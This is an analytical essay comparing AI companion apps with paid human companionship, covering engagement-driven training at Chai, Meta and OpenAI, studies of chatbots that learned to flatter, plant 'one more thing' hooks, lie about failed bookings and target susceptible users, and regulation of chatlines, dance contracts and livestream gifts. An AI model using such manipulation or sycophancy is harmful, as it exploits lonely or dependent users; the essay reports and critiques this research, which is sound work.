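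Some of these statements can be checked without settling whether software feels anything. A character's promise that it will always be there depends on the company's finances, and Soulmate's users lost their companions when the app shut down. "I've been thinking about you all day" is usually false because a chatbot normally computes nothing for a user between messages. A promise to keep a secret depends on who can read the logs. A company could remove all three kinds of statement and still let users play at being in love.

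### Limits that came with human workers

People who sell companionship get tired, go home, have other customers, need to be paid and sometimes feel bad about what they do. Each of these limits could cut a conversation short or keep it from starting, though nobody introduced them to protect customers.

Shift work had already removed two of these limits before software arrived. When Asia got tired, another operator could take over his characters, and a character with writers in several countries could reply at any hour. Handovers did leave traces, such as the contradictions that may have given Fry's correspondent away. Software also contradicts itself, but the contradictions reveal less to a user who already knows what she is talking to.

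A chatter who handles four inboxes can give each customer only limited attention, because replying to one keeps the others waiting. With software, a six-hour conversation with one user doesn't delay replies to anyone else, so the company has no reason to end it for other users' sake.

Wages made companies selective about whom they pursued. If an operator costs six cents a message and a customer's reply brings in $1, a company can send about 16 messages for every reply before it loses money. If software costs five cents an hour, as in the earlier invented example, and writes 30 messages an hour, the same dollar pays for 600. An app can therefore afford to keep talking to people whom a chat site would have dropped, including some lonely people who couldn't otherwise afford company.

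Conscience was the least reliable limit. The woman who spoke to the BBC said that she was "technically" scamming her customers, but she took the work because her family needed the money. Rob quit after eight months, but an agency can usually find a replacement. Managers can also shape how workers show feeling. *The platformization of emotions* (He and Agur, 2025) draws on interviews with 27 people who keep clients company while playing video games on the platform E-Pal. The paper found that E-Pal used performance ratings and game-like rewards to regulate workers' emotional behaviour towards clients.

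Still, some workers did more for customers than their instructions required. Angelo, an operator in the Philippines, told men who mentioned suicide that he cared about them and asked them not to do it. Texting Factory, one of four platforms he worked for, told its operators not to engage in such conversations. Much of what outsiders know about these companies' methods comes from workers who disliked the job and talked to reporters. Companion apps also have employees with consciences, but far fewer per customer, and those employees are more likely to see cancellation figures than a message from a lonely customer.

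A company can program software to respond to every mention of suicide, refuse to sell anything late at night or stop after an hour, and the software will do so more consistently than tired, underpaid operators with sales targets. But a host has to sleep whatever his club's policy is, while the software's limits depend on the company keeping them even when they cost it money.

### What the workers are spared

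The strongest argument for using software is that this work harms people. Althea said she got used to sexual pictures from strangers within days, assuming that 200 of her 300 daily messages might bring one. Asia wrote that he had "no love deposits left" for his wife. The partner of one of his colleagues left him and took their two-year-old son. Software can take over these conversations without harming anyone in this way, unless it turns out to have feelings.

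An invented character also removes some physical danger, because it has no home where a fan could turn up. Soneji, Hamilton and colleagues (2024), in *I feel physically safe but not politically safe*, studied the threats OnlyFans performers face, including obsessive fans and stalking. Managers can be dangerous as well. According to MyJoyOnline, Rebecca, a performer from South Wales, told the BBC that her agency had threatened her daughter and sent masked men to attack her at home, after a dispute that escalated when she changed her login details. Replacing the agency's chatters with software wouldn't have protected her if the same people still controlled her account.

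Jealousy between customers should also fade, since most users talk to their character in private. But a user's spouse may be as jealous of an AI partner as of a human one.

When software replaces chatters, they are spared the work but also lose the pay. Mylene Cabalona, president of a union for outsourced workers in the Philippines, told the BBC she worried about how little regulation protects chatters, but said such online jobs let people earn money from home and can pay more than some local entry-level work. Asia called the job filthy and suffocating, and took no comfort in the thought that a machine might do it better.

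## How software learns what keeps people talking

Texting Factory made its operators end every message with a question, presumably because someone there thought questions get men to write back. Software trained on users' conversations can pick up the same tactic without anyone at the company thinking of it. If people answer questions more often than statements, training the software to get replies will make it ask more questions. The same applies to flattery, cliffhangers and anything else that gets replies.

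The company first logs conversations and chooses a signal, which is a countable event in them. This might be another message from the user, a return visit the next day or a thumbs-up. The company then trains a second program, called a reward model, to estimate how likely a given reply is to produce the signal. It can use these estimates to choose which of several drafted replies the chatbot sends. It can also adjust the chatbot itself to write high-scoring replies more often, which engineers call reinforcement learning. Staff choose the signal, but they don't have to write or read the replies that score well.

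### Chai's live tests

Chai Research, whose app offers chatbots that play friends, mentors and fictional characters, published its method early. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) started with a freely available language model and trained it further on novels, because training on ordinary dialogue had made it bland. Paying people to rank its replies would have been slow and expensive, so they used what Chai's customers did after the chatbot replied. Their data came from 50 million partial conversations, each ending with a chatbot reply.

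In the simplest version, a reply counted as engaging if the user wrote again. The chatbot itself stayed the same, but it drafted four replies to each message, and the user saw only the one that the reward model scored highest.

The researchers then split new users into groups of at least 10,000 and followed them for 30 days. One group got the plain chatbot, while the others got versions with reward models that predicted different signals.

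| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in share of users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user writes again | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These changes are relative to the plain chatbot. If, hypothetically, 10% of its users had still been active on day 30, the best version would have kept about 13%. The retention figures have a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points either way.

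The signal that lengthened conversations most was also the least effective at bringing people back. Asking for a different reply is a sign of dissatisfaction, so a company that depends on subscriptions has some reason to avoid annoying people as well as to keep them typing. But Irvine and colleagues don't report whether anyone was better off or analyse what the winning replies had in common. The paper is also unfinished in places, with "X%" printed where a result should be.

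Companies with many users have an advantage in this kind of work because they can collect more training data. Ten times as much training data added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, while a reward model ten times as large added 5. Drafting 16 replies instead of 4 lengthened conversations by a further 13.6%, but it required more computing. An extra second of waiting shortened conversations by 3%.

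### One goodbye, two signals

An invented example shows how a hook could spread through such a system. When a user says good night, the chatbot usually drafts a warm close, such as "Sleep well", but one draft in ten is a hook, such as "Before you go, there's something I never told you." In the logs, 10% of users wrote again after a warm close and 40% after a hook. A reward model that predicts whether the user will write again therefore scores the warm close at 0.1 and the hook at 0.4.

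If the system sends the best of four drafts, the user gets a hook whenever at least one of the four is a hook. The chance of that is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%, so users receive more than three times as many hooks as before, although the chatbot drafts them at the same rate. If the company then trains the chatbot to imitate the replies it sent, 34% of its drafts will be hooks, and choosing the best of four will raise the share sent to 81%. Another round of training and selection will raise it above 99%.

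Now suppose the app asks users the next morning whether they were glad about how the conversation ended. After a warm close 80% say yes, and after a hook 50% do. The app then sends a warm close whenever the four drafts include one, so a user of the original chatbot gets a hook only if all four drafts are hooks, which happens once in 10,000 goodbyes (0.1⁴).

How a company words its questions to users matters. In the farewell experiments, people called the hint of "one more thing" manipulative, but it didn't make them more inclined to quit. A company that asked only whether they planned to keep the app might therefore continue sending these hints.

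In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained two sales chatbots for a simulated shop, using ratings from a language model. One was trained on ratings given straight after the conversation, and the other on ratings given after the language model had been shown a possible outcome of the purchase. Then 200 people each used one of the chatbots to shop for products with a required feature.

Right after the chat, the shoppers rated the two almost equally, at 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. When buyers learned whether their product had the feature, the rating of the chatbot trained on immediate approval fell to 2.65, while the other stayed at 3.71. With the chatbot trained on immediate approval, 64% regretted their decision, compared with 23% with the other. In one of the researchers' examples, training on immediate approval led a chatbot to claim that televisions had a resolution they lacked.

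Users can check a television's resolution, but a companion is harder to judge because months of conversation with it may change what they think a good evening is.

### Hearts and farewells at Meta

Training a chatbot to attract heart reactions can make it end conversations too early. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's general-purpose chatbot to attract hearts, while also rewarding helpfulness and safety. Users gave hearts to about one message in a thousand. Those who gave more on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week, so the researchers took hearts as a sign of satisfaction.

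In a live test, the chatbot version trained with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them. The increases were largest in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. But the share of its replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and its replies contained about half as many follow-up questions. Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the chatbot had learned to end conversations, sometimes when the user had only said hello. Its helpfulness score also fell by 16%.

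This is the opposite of the hook, yet it came from a similar company with the same interest in repeat visits. The same commercial aim can therefore lead to different chatbot behavior. Engineers have to turn the aim into something they can measure, and the chatbot learns whatever behavior happens to correlate with that measure.

Meta has also trained characters for social chat on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, with engagement as the stated goal. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes eight versions released between August 2024 and April 2025. In week-long live tests, seven of the eight increased both how regularly people used the characters, by up to 8.8%, and how much they used them, by up to 19.4%.

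Paid annotators provided the main signal by comparing how engaging replies were. The team also predicted whether a user would write again within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up, but used these predictions only to help choose training examples. It found the predictions too easy to exploit if used directly for reinforcement learning, partly because users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery is common.

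The reward model built on the annotators' choices could also mislead. On prompts from real users, it scored one new version's replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, yet people who used the characters used them 2.9% less. The team afterwards treated any rate above 65% as a warning, which protects the company from a reward model that no longer predicts engagement. Meta had separate filters for unsafe content, but Nie and colleagues don't report whether people who used the characters more were better off.

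### Two users in a hundred

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) asked what happens when some users reward harmful replies. They had language models play the users and rate replies with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, then trained small chatbots on this feedback in repeated rounds. When every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, the chatbots learned within a few rounds to encourage drug use and to say that a failed booking had gone through.

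In another experiment, which imitated conversations with a therapist, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them to do something harmful. The chatbot learned to encourage those users and to behave properly with nearly everyone else. The 2% had profiles suggesting that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the researchers got similar results when the profiles didn't reveal this.

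Training on user approval would favour a chatbot that can tell which users reward harmful encouragement. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 users give a thumbs-up only for harmful encouragement and the other 980 only for careful advice. A chatbot that is careful with everyone gets 980 thumbs-ups, one that encourages everyone gets 20, and one that gives each group what it rewards gets all 1,000. If the chatbot changed from careful to selective, the company would see approval rise from 98% to 100%.

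The obvious remedies worked poorly. Adding ordinary safety examples, even as three-quarters of the training data, barely reduced the harmful behaviour, though it improved the chatbot's scores on standard safety tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and began talking users out of travelling. When only 2% of users were susceptible, standard tests for flattery and toxic language found no difference between the trained chatbot and the original.

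These results show that training can teach a model to single out susceptible users if some users reward harmful responses. They can't show how many real people would reward such responses, because the researchers told the simulated users what to reward. The conversations also lasted only one or two exchanges, and training on longer ones was unstable.

Later studies support part of the argument. The shopping trial found that real people regretted following the advice of a chatbot trained for immediate approval, and Meta's tests showed that chatbots exploit quirks in real users' reactions. However, Meta's chatbot learned to say goodbye too often, which is annoying but hardly dangerous. No published study appears to have checked whether a chatbot trained on real users' reactions treats a susceptible minority differently. A company could check by reading what its chatbot writes to users who seem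 lonely or dependent, since an average over all users would hide any difference.

### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, and the company began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal limiting sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear.

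Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. But the company had no release test for sycophancy, its other tests looked good, and users in a small live trial liked the new version. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call". In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

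This is strong evidence that user ratings can push a widely used product towards flattery, since the company had the data and was admitting a mistake. How much the ratings contributed is less clear, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and also mentioned changes to memory. Fortune (2025) describes instructions, published by someone known as Pliny, that told the model to "match the user's vibe", so one cause may have been a written instruction rather than the ratings. Some of the trouble also came before the update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* that OpenAI's leaders were already receiving puzzling emails in March from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had.

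Waiting longer for users' opinions would not have settled every case. In early 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February. Fortune (2026) estimated that about 100,000 people still used it every day. Some protested, partly because its successor seemed cold. Many of them would presumably have rated GPT-4o well after months of use, whether or not it was good for them.

### What the laboratories changed

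After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to hold back models with personality problems even if live trials looked good. It also said it would give long-term satisfaction more weight. That could mean asking people later what they think or counting who comes back, though counting returns would reward attachment of any kind. In August 2025, the company added a warning about overuse and said its new model, GPT-5, was less sycophantic, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*.

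Laboratories have also begun to test whether AI manipulates real people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) extends tests that Google reported for its Gemini 3 Pro model. People in the United States, Britain and India talked with an AI about public policy, money or health. The researchers measured how often the AI used manipulative tactics and, separately, whether people changed their beliefs or behaviour. A test of AI companions would need both measures, because a plea to stay may be manipulative even when the user ignores it.

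### Testing how chatbots respond to attachment

Outsiders can't see most companies' training signals, but they can test the finished chatbots. *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) sorted four models' replies to 368 messages written to resemble those that attached users send. All four models encouraged companionship much more often than they set limits.

A single reply can't show what happens as a user grows more attached. In *CoMPASS*, Singh, Keavney and colleagues (2026) had a language model play four adults, including a recently widowed retiree, who became steadily more attached over up to 12 exchanges. They tested eight models that were free to use in April 2026, producing 800 conversations. Two other models scored each reply from 0, for keeping a boundary, to 3, for actively encouraging the attachment.

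The main judge gave Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 an average score of 0.14 and an older Grok model from xAI an average of 0.99. Even 0.99 counts as neutral on the scale, but these averages include ordinary conversations and early exchanges. In the most demanding conversations, the Grok models and Google's Gemini 3 Flash had passed 1.5 by the twelfth exchange, while both Claude models stayed below 0.5. One Grok model told a user, "Yes, come to me first—I'm always here, 24/7, no appointments."

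The ranking of the eight models is more reliable than the size of the gap between them. The main judge was a Claude model, the same one that simulated the users, and might have been biased towards other Claude models. The other judge, from OpenAI, ranked the models in almost the same order, but its highest average was 2.4 times its lowest, compared with 7.1 times for the main judge.

Large and small models from the same company had similar scores, which Singh and colleagues take as a sign that companies' training choices matter more than model size. That seems right, but we can't tell from the scores whether a reward signal, the training text or a written rule made the difference.

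*CompanionBench* (2026), which tests companionship in Chinese and English, tries to distinguish useful support from displays of warmth. Models built for role-play ranked near the bottom, although they were the most immersive. A user judging by how real they felt would probably have ranked them much higher.

### What is known about companion apps

Chai and Meta have described the signals they use, and OpenAI has confirmed that it trained on users' ratings. Most companion companies have published nothing comparable, and Nie and colleagues call the methods of Character.AI and Replika "opaque". Without such disclosures, it is only an inference that the clinging farewells in the audit of six apps came from training for engagement rather than from written instructions or characters that users created.

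Chai's results in that audit count against a simple version of the inference. Its engagement training is the best documented of the six apps, yet it had the lowest rate of clinging farewells among the five that produced any. Its method may have changed since 2023, or its training signals may never have favoured hooks. Irvine and colleagues released models and data, so outsiders could test the older system by giving a reward model pairs of replies to the same goodbye, one warm and one with a hook, and comparing the scores.

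### Hosts and engineers

Hosts also learn from results. At Fantasy they could watch colleagues work, listen to veterans such as Ryu and compare themselves on the sales chart. The chart recorded what a customer spent but not how she was the next morning, a gap that Holmström and Milgrom's argument would predict. A reward model trained on the next message has much the same gap.

Software gets results faster than a host does, and from far more people. Fantasy updated its chart weekly for most of the month, while Chai's shorter tests could take as little as twelve hours. With 10,000 users in each group, a rise from 10% to 11% in the share who come back is unlikely to be due to chance. A host who tried each of two lines on 20 women would need a rise from 10% to about 40% to be equally sure. He may therefore keep using a line that does nothing. A company can find and keep many improvements too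 small for a host to notice.

Chai's reward model had far less information about each user than a host has about a regular customer. In most of the tests, its input was no more than roughly the last 200 words of a conversation, which it compared with patterns from millions of other conversations. A chatbot can therefore adapt to a new user at once, drawing on strangers who wrote in a similar way. A good host also spots a lonely customer quickly, but he can decide to leave her alone.

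The hardest difference to judge is intention. When Yoshi told a customer that she was the only person he could turn to, he knew why he was saying it. At Chai, no employee chose a particular reply. Irvine and colleagues openly aimed for longer conversations and more returning users, assuming that people stay when they find a chatbot captivating, but they left the software to produce replies that would have this effect.

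The company behind a companion app is in a similar position to a club owner who pays commission, posts a sales chart and never asks how his hosts sell, except that the club's customers can also blame the host. The company chose the signal the software learns from and can read the replies, so it bears most of the responsibility, though some belongs to users who create manipulative characters for others.

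A company may not have foreseen what its software would learn from the training signal. That excuse has been weaker since OpenAI publicly explained its mistake, and it fails once the company has seen the behaviour in its own logs. If its staff know that hooks they didn't write are keeping people up at night and leave them in place, they are choosing to use them.

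## Limits on price, time and contracts

A company can retrain a chatbot that keeps people up at night. Governments often regulated the older trades more bluntly, by limiting how much a customer could spend before having to decide again. They set such limits for telephone chat, dance lessons and livestream gifts after some customers ran up bills that shocked them or their families. Most of these rules do not regulate the conversation itself.

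### The 900-number rules in the United States

American pay-per-call services boomed in the late 1980s. People dialled a number beginning with 900 for horoscopes, medical advice or conversation, and paid up to several dollars a minute through their phone bill. Many complained that they hadn't understood the price.

Congress responded in October 1992 with the Telephone Disclosure and Dispute Resolution Act. Its instructions to the FTC, now in Title 15 of the U.S. Code, led to the 900-Number Rule, which took effect in November 1993. Any call that could cost more than $2 had to open with a free message describing the service, its price and when charging would start. Callers who hung up before charging started paid nothing. A company could let regular callers skip the message, but it had to disable that option for a time after raising its price.

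Companies also couldn't aim 900 services at children under 12 unless the services were genuinely educational. The FTC's *Complying with the 900-Number Rule* (2013) explains that a call to a cartoon character would not count as educational just because it included some facts. The Los Angeles Times' *FTC Adopts Strict Rules for 900 Numbers* (1993) reported that the ban was expected to end the Santa Claus lines that appeared every December.

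Sellers billed for chats through the phone company, so a customer who refused to pay might lose their phone service. The Federal Communications Commission barred phone companies from disconnecting customers over unpaid 900 charges, according to the FTC's *900-Number Rule Review* (1997). It also required them to block 900 numbers from a line if the customer asked. Blocking helps people whose resolve weakens at night, like the user in Gruber and Kőszegi's model, because a block requested in the morning is still in place.

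The FTC set no maximum price, which disappointed the campaign group Consumer Action. It did require advertisements for recorded programmes to state the full cost, such as $29.50 for ten minutes at $2.95 a minute. Live conversations were exempt because nobody knows in advance how long they will last, so someone phoning for company learned the price per minute but not the likely total. Congress had asked the FTC to consider a tone to mark the passing of time in live group calls, but did not require one.

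There is little evidence of the Rule's effect. The Los Angeles Times reported an estimate that industry revenue fell from $880 million in 1991 to $550 million in 1992, and an industry spokesman said that the regulations had already driven out the bad actors. But Congress passed the Act in late October 1992 and the Rule took effect a year later, so most of the fall came before either applied. Some firms may have left because they expected the rules. Many customers had also received their first large bill by then and may have spent less as a result.

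### The British call that stops charging at £40

In Britain, a 17-year-old ran up a £1,570.41 bill phoning a chatline to talk to girls in England, according to Lisburn Today's *Shocked at £1,500 phone bill*. He had thought the calls cost 10p a minute. He was out of work and didn't socialise much, and his father believed he was trying to beat boredom.

One early British remedy was a compensation scheme for chatlines, which a competition inquiry recommended in 1989 and which was operating by 1991, a minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1991). Companies later failed to pay into a fund for people whose phones others had used without permission, and this effectively ended live chatlines, according to The Independent's *Telecommunications*. Callers could still use "virtual" chatlines, where they exchanged recorded messages. They made more than 15 million of these calls a year, at about £2 each on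 average, but a handful of disputed bills ran to four figures. The premium-rate regulator, ICSTIS, proposed a warning after every £10 of spending.

In July 1994 BT, the main telephone company, took the stricter step of making people apply for a PIN before they could call adult services. Fagan (1994) reported in *Chattabox accuses BT* that the chatline company Chattabox had cut its staff from 70 to 4 within about three weeks. Chattabox said that 20,000 requests for application forms had led to only 5,500 PINs. BT put the number at 6,000 and said this matched demand.

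That is the largest recorded effect of any of these telephone rules, but the staff figures come from a company that wanted BT to drop the PIN, and they don't show who stopped calling. Having to apply may have protected teenagers and people with large bills, but it probably also put off adults who could afford the calls and were embarrassed to ask.

Regulators later settled on spending caps. By 2015, the rule that a call to a live service such as a sex line or a telephone psychic had to end once it had cost about £30 had stood for more than 16 years. Ofcom, the communications regulator, explains in *Approval of the PhonepayPlus Code of Practice (thirteenth Edition)* (2015) that it singled out these services because they can be compulsive and because callers find it hard to keep track of the cost during a live conversation. In research for the industry's regulator, 91% of consumers welcomed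 caps.

The maximum price was about to rise from £1.28 to £3 a minute before tax, so the regulator planned to raise the cap and require a reminder at £15 and the caller's active agreement to continue at around £30. *The Regulation of Premium Rate Services Order 2024* (2024), which replaced the industry code in February 2025, kept this approach. Under Ofcom's draft of the order, the company must tell the caller when the charge reaches £15, stop charging at £30 unless the caller expressly agrees to go on, and stop charging for that call altogether at £40. Ofcom made only minor changes to this article in the final version, according to its statement *The future regulation of phone-paid services* (2024).

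| Stage of the call | Charge | Time at the old maximum price | Time at £3 a minute plus tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | £15 | 9.8 minutes | 4.2 minutes |
| Caller must agree to continue | £30 | 19.5 minutes | 8.3 minutes |
| Charging stops | £40 | 26 minutes | 11.1 minutes |

A trade association had wanted reminders based on time rather than money. At the new maximum price, a caller who got a reminder after ten minutes would already have spent £36. The regulator thought it was more important for callers to know how much they had spent, which seems right for any service whose price per minute can change.

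The old code made the company end the call at £40. Under the new order, the company may continue the call without charging, although Ofcom expects most companies to hang up. If it does continue, the caller's phone company can still add its access charge. The caller can also ring back, and the count restarts from zero. At £40 a call, the 17-year-old could have reached his £1,570 in 40 calls, or about three a week over three months. The cap would have interrupted him often, and the price announcement would have corrected his mistake about the 10p, but neither would have set a limit on his total.

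Mobjizz, a company that opposed the 2015 cap, argued that adults should be responsible for what they choose to buy. This objection is weaker against a cap on each call than against a monthly cap, because an adult who wants to spend another £40 can call again. Ofcom replied that the cap addressed a real risk without burdening companies more than necessary.

### Texts, children and vulnerable customers

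The 2024 order treats paid text chat between customers more leniently than live calls. The company must send a free notice each time the customer spends another £10, but it can keep charging. Ofcom's draft required this notice to be separate from anything else the company sends as part of the service, so it couldn't hide the notice in a flirtatious message.

Children's spending is limited both per purchase and per month. In 2015, the regulator had received complaints about children's bills of more than £1,000, often for purchases inside apps. It first suggested limits of £3 for a single purchase and either £12 or £20 a month, but settled on £5 and £20, partly because average pocket money was then £5.98 a week. The 2024 order keeps those amounts and forbids companies from exploiting a child's "credulity, inexperience or sense of loyalty". Under-18s can't use chatlines or sexual services at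 all, and companies have to check ages. Ofcom justified the ban partly by saying that such services are addictive or could lead to long-term use.

To protect vulnerable adults, an earlier code banned services that sought to take advantage of a customer's personal circumstances, but the regulator found it hard to prove that a company had meant to do so. Companies must now take reasonable steps to identify and reduce risks to vulnerable customers. Ofcom's draft listed emotional distress, age and illness as things that can make a customer vulnerable. Companies can assess groups of customers rather than individuals, so a chatline could not excuse itself by saying it knew nothing about a particular caller. It might have to consider the risks to people who phone late at night several times a week.

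Nobody appears to have measured whether the caps reduce harm. Ofcom's *Annual Market Review for Phone-paid Services 2025/26* (2026) reports that complaints about all phone-paid services fell from 800 to 159 in the year after Ofcom took over, but attributes part of the fall to a new complaints process. The figures are also of little use for judging chat services, because premium-rate voice calls of every kind brought in only 6% of the market's revenue and most complaints came from people charged for something they hadn't requested. The companies' billing records would be more useful, because they could show how many callers hang up when asked for consent at £30 and how many reach £40 and call straight back.

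### How sellers moved around the rules

The American Rule covered only 900 numbers, and it exempted calls made under a contract agreed in advance or charged to a credit card. Both exemptions had some justification, because a contract was valid only if the company had first disclosed its terms, and credit card customers could dispute charges under a different law. In 1996 Congress let the FTC extend the Rule to similar services on other numbers, and the following year the FTC asked for evidence about calls routed abroad.

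In Britain, Ofcom had set aside numbers starting with 090 so that people could recognise and block expensive services. Some companies ran chat and sex lines on 0871 numbers instead, which a block on 090 didn't stop. Osborne Clarke's *ICSTIS clamps down on 0871 line abuse* reports that the regulator, ICSTIS, ruled this a breach and gave the companies until February 2006 to stop.

Internet users could also run up premium-rate charges without dialling anything, because software could connect their computers to a premium number. Osborne Clarke's *Challenges ahead for premium rate regulator* reports that enquiries to the British regulator's helpline rose from 40,000 in 1999 to more than 120,000 in 2001. Half came from people with internet-related premium charges on their bills. Pinsent Masons' *10000 fine for on line adult service* describes a case in which the company behind an adult service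 admitted that its automatic cut-off had failed. The company agreed to refund customers whose calls had cost more than £20, and the regulator fined it £10,000.

Other companies ignored the rules. *ICSTIS tells sex lines to clean up their act* (The Register, 2007) reported that some sex lines were starting without the required warnings and others were leaving callers on hold. Keeping callers on hold is an easy way to earn money when calls are charged by the minute, and a spending cap limits how much a company can make this way.

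Most of the British limits do not apply to AI companions, even if a user pays through her phone bill. Ofcom's draft defined a call as speech between two or more persons, and the notices for text chat apply to services that connect customers with each other. An app where the customer talks only to software fits neither description. The rules on ending subscriptions and protecting vulnerable customers could still apply, but only while the app charges through the phone bill, and most apps take cards or charge through an app store.

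### Dance lessons bought faster than anyone could take them

Spending caps suit metered services because the bill can keep growing and each extra minute seems cheap. When a customer pays in advance, she loses the money when she signs, so the law has to limit the contract instead.

Audrey Vokes, a 51-year-old widow with no family, went to a dance party at an Arthur Murray studio in Florida in 1961. The studio sold her eight half-hour lessons for $14.50. In less than sixteen months, it then sold her fourteen courses totalling 2,302 hours for $31,090.45. According to her complaint, the staff kept praising her grace and progress and told her she was becoming an accomplished dancer, although she had no aptitude and struggled to hear the beat.

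Vokes paid about $13.50 an hour, so a cap on the hourly rate would hardly have helped her. The problem was the number of hours she bought. She would have had to dance for nearly five hours every day to take all those lessons in sixteen months. The cheap first lessons and steady compliments resemble a host's methods, but Vokes had prepaid for years of attention, whereas a host-club customer with an open tab owes money for evenings she has already had.

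In *Vokes v. Arthur Murray* (1968), the dance studio argued that its compliments were opinions, and courts do not usually treat a mistaken opinion as fraud. A Florida appeals court let Vokes's case go ahead, reasoning that a customer may treat an opinion as a statement of fact when it comes from someone who knows much more about the subject. The court was deciding only whether her complaint was legally sufficient, so it assumed her account was true and did not decide whether the studio had lied.

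Lawsuits like this help only a few customers, years after they have paid. Regulators and legislators therefore limited the contracts themselves. In 1972, another appeals court upheld an FTC order that barred a group of Arthur Murray studios from signing up a student for more than $1,500. Several states passed laws restricting the size or length of dance contracts and requiring refunds. California's law forbids contracts that last for the buyer's lifetime and limits the payment period to a year. Students can cancel at any time and get back the money for lessons they haven't taken.

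The refund may protect customers more than the cap. Without one, the studio kept the full $13.50 for each hour Vokes never took, and made more from it than from an hour it had to teach. If she can cancel and recover the money, the studio gains nothing by selling her hours she will never use. A cap on each contract is easier to get around, because the studio can sell another contract the next month unless the cap counts everything the customer has outstanding. Vokes's fourteen courses averaged about $2,200 each, so under a $1,500 limit the studio could have sold her the same hours in 21 contracts instead of 14.

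A refund also helps only customers who ask for it. A student who still believes she is nearly ready for the ballroom won't ask, and the flattery that persuaded her to buy lessons will discourage her from stopping. No study appears to have compared dance students' losses before and after these laws.

### Gifts on Chinese livestreams

Livestream viewers buy gifts without a meter or a contract, and can send hundreds in an evening. Many families in China found that a child had spent their savings this way. In November 2020, the country's broadcasting regulator told platforms to register givers under their real names, stop minors from sending gifts, and limit how much any user could spend per gift, per day and per month.

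The reminder works much like the British one. When a user has spent half the daily or monthly limit, the platform must notify him and get him to confirm, for example by text message, before he can give more. At the limit, it must suspend gifts until the next day or month. This closes the gap in the British cap, because a user can't reset the total by leaving and returning. But the regulator let the platforms set the limits, and a platform that earns a share of each gift has an incentive to set them high.

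In 2022, Chinese authorities ordered the removal of the lists that ranked givers, repeated the ban on gifts from minors and restricted gift contests during peak evening hours. The country's highest court had said in 2020 that parents could recover money a child had spent without their consent if the amount was out of proportion to the child's age. To recover it, parents have to show that the child sent the gifts, which is difficult when the account belongs to an adult.

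No published study appears to have measured whether these gift limits reduced spending. The closest evidence concerns China's 2019 rule restricting under-18s to 90 minutes of online games on most days. *No Evidence That Chinese Playtime Mandates Reduced Heavy Gaming in One Segment of the Video Games Industry* (Zendle and colleagues, 2023) examined about seven billion hours of play and found no credible sign that heavy play had fallen. The records didn't identify children, so adults' play might have hidden a fall among them. Children may also have used adults' accounts, which would weaken a ban on gifts in the same way.

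### What a cap would look like on a companion app

A flat monthly subscription already caps spending, but a subscriber can still lose time, or money on a plan she no longer wants. The dance-studio remedies suit long plans. If someone pays €78.99 for a year of Replika and leaves after three months, a refund proportional to the unused time would be €59.24. The company might object that she had paid about €20 for three months, roughly what another user paid for one. It could fairly charge her the monthly price for the months she used, leaving a refund of about €19, or it could raise the price of the yearly plan.

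Renewals need a reminder as well. The British rules require a free one between 7 and 30 days before a subscriber's last chance to cancel a fixed-term plan. The reminder would mainly help people who have forgotten the charge.

A "lifetime" plan deserves the same suspicion as lifetime dance lessons, because the customer prepays for company that the seller may not stay in business to provide. Soulmate's users learned this when the app closed.

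Message credits and gifts for the character are more like a telephone call, because nothing stops the total from growing. A workable version of the British rule could require the app to notify users after each £10 they spend, get their active consent at £30 and block further spending at a monthly limit, with all amounts in real money rather than tokens. The limit would have to cover every purchase in the app, or the company could move its sales from messages to outfits.

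The notice should come from outside the conversation, as Ofcom's draft required for text chat. If the character can reply that it would hate to say goodbye now, the company can use the notice to sell more time. A user might reach the limit while telling the character about a bereavement, and cutting her off could hurt her. Britain's change of 2024 suggests a better arrangement, in which the charging stops but the conversation can continue. Continuing without charge is expensive for a chatline that has to pay an operator, but in the earlier invented example an hour of computing cost five cents.

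A monthly limit would affect few customers but a large share of revenue. Suppose an app has 1,000 paying users, of whom 990 spend $5 a month on credits and ten spend $700. The ten provide about 59% of the revenue, the same share as the top 1% of buyers in the iPhone data. A $100 limit would affect only those ten, but it would cut monthly revenue from $11,950 to $5,950. The company would have a strong motive to fight the rule or evade it, such as by opening a second app with a separate limit.

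App stores could prevent some of this because they see purchases across many apps, much as phone companies could block every 900 number at once. But they take a commission on many of those purchases, so they would need a legal duty to do it. The store's limit would not cover customers who pay by card on a company's website, so card issuers would have to apply one instead.

Wealthy customers could reasonably complain that spending $100 a month is none of the state's business. An alternative is to let each user set her own limit, which she could lower at once but raise only after a delay of a day or more. The delay would prevent impulsive increases but allow considered ones. But people in trouble might never set a limit unless the app required them to choose one before their first purchase.

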